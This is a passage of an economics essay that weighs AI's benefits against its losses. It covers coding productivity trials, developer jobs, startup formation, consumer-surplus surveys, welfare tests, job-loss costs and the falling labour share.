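Controlled trials avoid some of these problems by comparing similar work with and without AI. The first well-known one tested Copilot on a single task, writing a small web server in JavaScript. Developers with Copilot finished in 55.8 percent less time, according to Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. But everyone started from scratch and knew exactly what to build, which is when an assistant is most useful.

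Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues then studied ordinary work in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks a week, and junior developers gained most, much as novice support agents did. A separate analysis, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), measured pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a developer submits for review. It found increases of 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7 percent at the consulting firm Accenture. Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, but developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into more of them.

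Then METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

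Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had forecast that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. They knew their large, mature codebases very well and had the least to learn from an assistant, so the slowdown is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. Their mistaken belief matters beyond this study because most figures for time saved at work, including the American and Danish ones, rest on workers' own estimates.

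METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

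Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand. Holding back such tasks could make the measured saving too small. For example, if AI cut the time for half of a developer's tasks by 10 percent and for the other half by 60 percent, and the developer submitted only the first half, the trial would measure a 10 percent saving. The true average, for tasks of equal length, would be 35 percent.

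METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. That seems right for these developers, but it is hard to tell from the data how much larger. The best trial evidence on coding agents is weaker than the evidence on the tools they replaced, partly because the newer tools are better.

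METR has since tried asking developers separately about speed and value. A developer who now completes twice as many tasks, half of them trivial, has become faster but not twice as valuable, and a time trial would not measure the difference.

### Work that others would accept

Another approach is to ask whether AI's work is good enough to use. Standard benchmarks for AI programming mostly check whether code passes automated tests, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that scores rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. A project's maintainers might still reject working code because it duplicates something or will be hard to change later, and those faults take up a company's time long after the code first runs.

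Copilot's users accepted only about 30 percent of the code it suggested, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*. The same paper reports that newer models produce correct code more reliably but do worse when a task involves complicated links between parts of a program. Even a very capable model can leave people with a lot of checking. If nine of an agent's ten changes are right and the wrong one is not obvious, somebody has to check all ten.

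### Developers' jobs

Payroll employment in computer systems design, the American industry that writes software and runs systems for other companies, has fallen from its late-2022 peak, according to Esposito and Zhang, whose series runs to September 2026. The industry's payroll is an imperfect measure of programmers' employment because it excludes programmers employed directly by banks and retailers and includes accountants and sales staff at software consultancies.

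Young developers have done worse than the industry as a whole. In the first version of the ADP payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025. Some employers have explicitly tied hiring to AI. The e-commerce company Shopify told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more staff, a rule that mainly affects people not yet hired.

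The job site Indeed's index of American software development postings peaked in early 2022 at more than twice its pre-pandemic level and had fallen below its pre-pandemic level by 2024. More recent figures cover AI-exposed occupations in general, not just software development. Revelio Labs, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that by August 2026 postings in the most exposed occupations were 29 percent below those in the least exposed. But it also found that staff in AI-related roles had grown 19 percent since November 2022, against 3 percent in other roles. Revelio found too that firms using AI were adding staff faster than firms that weren't, though this may be because growing firms are more willing to buy new tools.

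A Harvard Business School study by Wilbur Xinyuan Chen and colleagues covers nearly all US job postings from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for routine roles fell 13 percent, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose 20 percent. Software development includes both kinds of work, which may be why senior engineers and graduates looking for a first job describe the job market so differently.

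### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring are the main explanations other than AI for young workers' losses in AI-exposed jobs, and both apply particularly to software companies. Higher rates especially hurt firms that depend on investors' money, because their profits lie far in the future.

A less familiar cause is a change in the tax rules. A 2017 law required American companies, from 2022, to deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of all at once. Under the old rule, a small firm that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only 10 percent of the salaries in the first year, so it had $900,000 of taxable profit and owed $189,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate, with no money left to pay it. With the same payroll, its deduction rose to 30 percent in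 the second year, 50 percent in the third and the full amount by the sixth. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

These causes explain the start of the decline better than AI does. Postings began falling months before ChatGPT's release, when the best available AI tool was an autocomplete for code. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mostly in junior roles. The displaced workers stayed unemployed longer and moved to jobs that paid less. It is similarly doubtful that AI caused these cuts, because exposed startups are likely to include many software firms, whose funding was drying up in those same months, and few companies could have replaced a junior programmer with the ChatGPT of early 2023.

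AI is a better explanation for why the jobs have not come back. Interest rates have fallen and the tax rule is gone, yet the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers kept widening up to June 2026, as coding agents improved. That gap covers all exposed occupations, not only programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a software slump cannot fully explain it. This does not show how much of the decline among developers is due to AI, because all of these causes affected them at once. AI probably contributed little to the first year or two of the fall and considerably more to the failure to recover.

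Whether developers' jobs eventually recover depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls. If output per developer rose 18 percent, as in the invented week, and prices fell to match, Bessen's rule implies about 8 percent more jobs at a price elasticity of 1.5 and about 8 percent fewer at 0.5. Nobody has a good estimate of that elasticity for software.

### New firms

Some people whom established companies no longer need or hire may start their own firms. AI tools that let a company manage with fewer programmers also let a founder build a product without hiring any.

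Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find 20 percent more startup formation in American industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. The new firms are smaller than usual, and many are outside the traditional technology hubs. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), by Edoardo Marchesi and Sixun Tang, scores industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. Firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in the industries where AI helps most, and the new firms there were more likely to survive and grow.

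Both results compare industries, so they could overstate the total effect. A founder who launches an app instead of opening a travel agency moves a firm from one industry to another without adding to the total. The effect also appears outside the United States. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese business registrations to compare small areas with more and fewer people skilled in AI. After ChatGPT's release, new firms surged in the areas with more AI-skilled people. All of the increase came from small firms, and it accounted for 6 percent of new firms nationally.

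The studies disagree about jobs. Bena and colleagues find that the extra startups produced net growth in employment and wages in exposed industries, including in the most exposed occupations. Gupta and colleagues find that new firms only offset the cuts at existing startups, so jobs moved between companies but total employment did not change.

Neither effect is visible in national payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries between late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026 and found that those more exposed to AI gained no more jobs from newly opened workplaces than others in the same sector. Existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, net of expansions, but new workplaces added more than that. The losses were 1.1 percentage points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference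 is not clear.

An increase in startups might barely change total employment. The payroll company Gusto reports in *Leaner Startups, More Founders* that startups founded in 2024 in industries where AI is useful had about 6 percent fewer employees after a year than similar firms founded in 2023. Suppose new firms employ 2 of every 100 workers in an industry. If the number of new firms rises 20 percent and each is 6 percent smaller, they would employ about 2.26 workers (2 × 1.2 × 0.94). A 0.3 percent drop in employment at existing firms would cancel the gain. Startups matter for employment mainly if they survive and grow, which took years in the computer era.

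Some of the new work may never appear on a payroll. The number of American businesses with no employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, after growing 2.1 percent the year before. Private payrolls grew by 0.89 million in 2024. Most one-person businesses are part-time, and no one has shown that AI caused the faster growth. A laid-off developer who registers as a freelancer and earns half as much also counts as a new business, so the increase could reflect new opportunities or lost jobs.

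## Weighing the benefits against the losses

Productivity figures do not show who receives the output, what happened to people who stopped working, or harm that nobody pays for. A programmer who loses a job and then freelances for half the income may still write as much code per hour. National productivity would hardly change, but the programmer's household would be much poorer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* notes that accidents and pollution can even raise GDP, because people spend money on repairs and cleanup. Judging whether AI's benefits exceed the losses requires estimates of both and a rule for adding them up.

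### Two tests of net benefit

A change passes the stricter of the two usual tests, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Few large technologies pass it. Mechanised spinning failed it because hand spinners lost work, even though cloth became cheaper.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Kaldor had in mind the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper and reduced landlords' incomes. The test lets economists ask whether a country has grown richer without first agreeing on how to share the money.

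One objection to the looser test is that compensation doesn't help the losers unless the winners pay it. If they do pay, everyone gains and the change passes the stricter test anyway. The looser test also counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

Suppose AI raises the incomes of 100 people from $100,000 to $101,000, while one worker falls from $50,000 to $20,000. Total income rises by $70,000. Economists often allow for the greater importance of money to poorer people by using logarithmic utility, in which a 1 percent change in income matters equally at every level of income. The sum is then

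100 × ln(101,000/100,000) + ln(20,000/50,000) = 0.995 − 0.916 = 0.08

The net welfare gain is barely positive, about equal to the combined gains of eight of the 100 winners. If a second worker suffers the same fall in income, total income still rises by $40,000, but welfare falls by 0.84.

| | One worker loses | Two workers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total income | +$70,000 | +$40,000 |
| Change in welfare, no compensation | +0.08 | −0.84 |
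| Cost to each winner of full compensation | $300 | $600 |
| Change in welfare if the winners pay | +0.70 | +0.40 |

Both cases pass the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but they pass the Pareto test only if the winners actually do so. Compensating the losers matters more here than how many there are, since an outcome with two compensated losers is better than one with a single uncompensated loser.

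The answer also depends on measuring utility as the logarithm of income. If utility is instead minus one divided by income, which gives still more weight to the poor, a single loser's loss of utility is about three times the combined gain of all 100 winners. No experiment can establish which formula is right, because the choice is partly a moral one.

### What free AI services are worth to users

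Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so prices reveal little about consumer surplus. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) instead asked people how much money they would want for giving up a service. Somebody who values a month of a service at $30 should refuse $20 and accept $50. Researchers offer different people different amounts and plot the share who would keep the service at each price, which gives a demand curve. According to slides from ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, participants in the original design risk really losing the service, so they have a reason to answer honestly.

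Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. They offered each user one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up every AI tool for a month. The area under the fitted demand curve, cut off at $500, gives the average monthly value per user. They multiplied this by the number of American users and by 12 to get the annual value for the United States.

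| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In an article quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI in 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies. Slides from a talk by Collis at Ivey Business School show that this estimate multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month. The July 2025 estimate of $116 billion also uses $98, so the increase comes entirely from counting more users.

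The latest estimate, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. That is a little over half a percent of American GDP. Value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth in those months came from new users.

### How far to trust the stated values

The average of $124.50 depends heavily on the roughly 12 percent of people who refused to give up AI even for $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 to the average (0.12 × 500). The typical user would give up AI for less than the price of a basic subscription. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the $500 limit as cautious, since some of those who refused might have held out for much more. That is right if the refusals were sincere, but if some people refused because they distrusted the offer or gave it little thought, the estimate is too high.

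The AI survey also relied on what people said they would do. The study accepts that these answers may be biased, but argues that the bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the growth more reliable than the level.

Payment records offer a rough check. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card transactions by 174 million Americans and found that about 2.9 percent of consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them paying $30 a month or less. In the survey, a quarter of AI users had a paid subscription, which would be about 14 percent of adults (0.255 × 0.56). Employers and relatives pay for some of those subscriptions, but the gap suggests that the online sample contains unusually keen users. The card data cannot show that the surplus is small, because people who are happy with a free chatbot have no reason to pay. But the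 data do suggest that users will keep much of the surplus, because customers switch easily between providers, which Egan and colleagues expect to hold prices down.

Caoui (2025), a preliminary draft, uses people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate that surplus per user rose by 38 to 54 percent between 2024 and 2025. The rise is $37.40 to $52.90 a month, which implies a starting value of about $98. That matches the survey's average, so the starting value probably comes from the survey and does not independently confirm it.

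Adding the $183 billion surplus to the figures for output and time saved could count some of the benefit twice. Nearly half of the users in the March survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than other users did. If it helps them earn more or finish sooner, part of the surplus may already be in those figures.

People may also want a service mainly because others have it. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone to leave. Something similar could apply to a student who uses a chatbot only to keep up with classmates, though it is less likely to apply to someone asking how to fix a boiler. Most people in the AI survey used chatbots to look for information, so this problem probably lowers the estimate without invalidating it.

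### What a lost job costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), the best-known study of layoffs, followed workers in Pennsylvania, where heavy industry collapsed in the early 1980s. It linked 13 years of quarterly earnings to information about each worker's employer, and compared 9,568 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in the sample had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, and the typical leaver was 37.

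Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that workers who left firms in distress lost an average of 25 percent of their annual earnings over the long term. Their pay began to fall before they left, and even those who found jobs in similar firms lost a great deal. The losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local job market and the worker's old industry. A worker on $50,000 who loses a quarter of it each year for 20 years gives up $250,000, or about $186,000 in today's money at a 3 percent discount rate.

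Firms may dismiss their least productive people, whose earnings would have lagged anyway. The three economists allowed for this by giving each worker a separate earnings trend. They also left out anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings, including people who never worked again, so the figure could understate the losses of the worst-hit workers. But the early 1980s were an unusually bad time to lose a job in western Pennsylvania. Five years after losing their jobs in the Great Recession, Washington state workers earned 16 percent less than comparable workers.

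If each loser lost 25 percent instead of the 60 percent in the example, the gains of 100 winners could outweigh the losses of three uncompensated losers under logarithmic utility, but not of four (4 × 0.288 = 1.15).

Job loss also appears to shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to deaths up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employers for many years, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later. In that first year, a risk of dying of 3 in 1,000 would rise to between 4.5 and 6 in 1,000. Their working paper, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, calculated that a man displaced at 40 would lose about 1.5 years of life if the higher risk lasted.

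Sick workers may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of job loss on mortality. A Dutch study, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, largely avoids this problem by using firms that closed, because a closing firm dismisses everyone. Among older men, job loss raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, apparently through stress and lifestyle changes. Dutch workers have better unemployment insurance than Americans, so replacing lost income may not remove the risk.

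These results apply to people who lose jobs they have held for years. In the American data, the people AI has most likely hurt so far are young people whom employers never hired, so multiplying their number by the Pennsylvania losses would not give a sound estimate of the harm. They may still lose a lot. New graduates in the majors most exposed to AI earned 13 percent less at first, according to the Census Bureau paper on college majors, but it is too early to know how long that will last.

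### Electricity, pollution and misuse

AI companies pay for their electricity, so its price already reduces their profits. The additional loss to count is the harm to other people, such as climate damage, dirty air, noise, and the cost of new power lines that utilities pass on to all their customers. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of every kind used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their use to more than double by 2030.

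In a hypothetical case where AI in the United States uses 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and generating each one emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, total emissions would be 40 million tonnes. Using the estimate of $190 of damage per tonne that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023, the climate damage would be $7.6 billion a year. That is small next to $183 billion of consumer surplus, even if electricity use were several times higher. But the people harmed, including those who live near power stations, are often not the ones who benefit.

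*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that data-centre construction has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Most of this increase is a transfer from laptop buyers to chip makers, which matters for fairness but roughly cancels out when gains and losses are added up.

The harm from misuse is much harder to value. Criminals use AI to write convincing scams, imitate voices, make sexual images of real people and find flaws in software. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, but that figure includes crimes that didn't involve AI. Few people would accept a strict count of total income as a measure of the damage, because it would treat stolen money as a transfer to the thief and count only the effort spent on theft and on preventing it as a loss.

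Rare disasters could dominate the calculation. A catastrophe that costs $10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. At 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 billion. A few years without a disaster is too little evidence to tell which probability is right, and the $90 billion difference is half of the estimated consumer surplus. Any estimate of AI's net benefit therefore depends partly on a guess about events that have not happened.

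### Automation that replaces well-paid workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation can fail the Kaldor-Hicks test when a job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere. They call the difference a rent. Firms buy a machine only if it is cheaper, so without a rent the saving should be enough to compensate the workers. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules or firms that pay extra to keep people motivated. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant work is not a rent.

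Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, a rent of 35 percent. If a machine does the same work for $24 an hour, the firm saves $3 an hour and the worker loses $7. The economy is $4 an hour poorer, because it spends $24 of resources to free up labour that produces $20. The firm still buys the machine because it costs less than the $27 wage. High rents make jobs more attractive to automate, so firms tend to automate these jobs first.

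Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation saves 30 percent of labour costs, a figure taken from industrial robots. Applied to the same worker at three sizes of rent, the arithmetic comes close to the results of their full model:

| Rent | Wage | Firm saves | Worker loses | Share of saving wasted | Share wasted in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 | $7.20 | $4 | 56% | 60% |
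| 35% | $27 | $8.10 | $7 | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | $30 | $9.00 | $10 | 111% | over 100% |

The central estimate of the rent is 35 percent. Using that estimate, automation between 1980 and 2016 saved enough to raise American total factor productivity by 3 percent, but the loss of good jobs reduced the gain to 0.3 percent. Total factor productivity rose about 30 percent over those years, so nearly all of the growth came from other technologies.

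Two patterns support the idea that workers lost rents. In groups exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where the better jobs were, and workers moved into jobs that people quit more often. Workers leaving jobs that were merely unpleasant would have moved into jobs that people quit less often. The size of the waste is less certain because the estimate applies the same 30 percent saving to every industry, and a larger saving would leave more of the gain intact. With a 50 percent saving and a 35 percent rent, about half the gain would be wasted (7/13.50).

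Whether this applies to AI depends on why office workers earn what they do. Replacing a lawyer with cheaper software is a real gain to society if the lawyer's fee reflects a rare skill, but if it reflects a rule that only licensed lawyers may do simple paperwork, part of the saving is rent the lawyer loses rather than a gain to society. Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence ends in 2016, before generative AI, and nobody has yet estimated how much of the pay in AI-exposed jobs is rent.

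### The labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the American labour share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. The gap between these figures overstates how much firms gained at workers' expense, because they use different price indexes and oil had pushed up consumer prices. Still, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent.

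Workers' pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If output per hour rises 10 percent while the share falls from 55 to 52 percent, hourly pay still rises by 4 percent (1.10 × 52/55). But owners of capital receive more of the gains, as they did during Engels' pause.

Automation lowers the labour share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, but the timing of the share's fall suggests that AI is not the main cause. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, 2026) reports that the share stayed near 63 percent until the end of the twentieth century and has fallen roughly 10 points since the early 2000s, with only about 1.6 points of that fall coming after the pandemic. It also finds that the recent drop resembles the declines after earlier recessions, and that it happened within industries rather than because output moved to industries with lower labour shares. AI could lower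 the share within industries, but so could anything that weakens workers' bargaining position.

There are several such explanations. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli finds that the return on capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the productivity growth to investment in equipment and research, and to workers staying in their jobs long enough to get better at them. The Economic Policy Institute blames weaker unions and a minimum wage that Congress has let inflation erode. It argues that employers with too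 much power can use any new technology to hold down pay.

AI may have contributed something since 2024, perhaps more through investors' expectations than through work it has taken over, but the aggregate figures cannot isolate its contribution. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far.

### Comparisons with a world without AI

Each cost and benefit is a difference from what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Without chatbots, people would still have search engines and human advisers, and the companies now building data centres would have spent some of the money on other things. Jacobson and colleagues could compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, but almost every country now uses AI, so no economy can serve as the comparison for national totals.

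The time horizon can also reverse the answer. Suppose the two losers in the example stay poor for 20 years and then retire, while the gains to the 100 winners continue with their successors. There is a net welfare loss of 0.84 a year for 20 years, then a net gain of 1 a year. The gains offset the losses after about 37 years, or about 59 years if future welfare is discounted by 3 percent a year. By then most of the people who lost are dead, and most of those who benefit were children or unborn when the losses began.

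Data from the next few years could also mislead in the other direction. Esposito and Zhang show that statistics can exaggerate displacement for years if they record job losses promptly and new work late. But new work may never catch up with the losses if AI keeps improving. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, on a measure that starts higher than the official one. A calculation based on AI's effects in 2026 would have little bearing on that economy.

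### The value of work itself

Replacing a worker's lost wages may not fully compensate them for losing a job. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in 1998, using German household surveys, that unemployment reduced people's satisfaction with life by far more than the loss of income could explain. Work also gives people a routine, colleagues and a sense of being useful, which fits the Dutch finding on stress. If the job is worth $10,000 a year beyond the pay to the worker in the example, the compensation needed rises from $30,000 to $40,000, and each winner's bill rises from $300 to $400.

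Many people would gladly work less for the same pay, and Korean workers seem to have done so by taking the time AI saved them as leisure. GDP also leaves out unpaid work such as caring for children and parents, so a person who swaps office hours for family care can lower measured output and still be better off. Losing a job is different from choosing to work less, though, and the evidence of harm comes from people who had no choice.

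### The burden of proof under each test

Under Pareto's test, a change is an improvement only if it leaves no one worse off. Nearly every earlier technology boom left some group worse off, so anyone who says AI will benefit everyone has to prove it. AI could still pass the test if the losers were compensated. A critic needs to identify only one group of losers but must show that AI caused their loss, and American hiring data are not yet enough to show this.

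Under the compensation test, who bears the burden of proof depends on how AI is used. Adults who choose to use a free chatbot presumably benefit from it, so a critic should have to show that they are mistaken or that the harm to others is larger. A firm's decision to automate a job is weaker evidence of a net benefit, because the firm's saving may come mostly from no longer paying a worker more than they could earn elsewhere. Anyone who claims a net gain from workplace automation should therefore show that it saves real resources and does not merely cut good wages. Both sides have to account for misuse and rare disasters, where the evidence is weakest.

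A claim about welfare also needs an estimate of how many people lose, how much and for how long, and a stated view of how much a dollar matters to people on different incomes. In the example, the answer depends on whether one or two people in about a hundred lose. National data cannot yet measure AI's losers that precisely, so confident claims of either a net gain or a net loss are not justified. In the example with two losers, full compensation would cost each winner $600 of a $1,000 gain. A government that relies on the winners' ability to pay but does not collect the money also has a duty to explain to the losers why they should accept the result.
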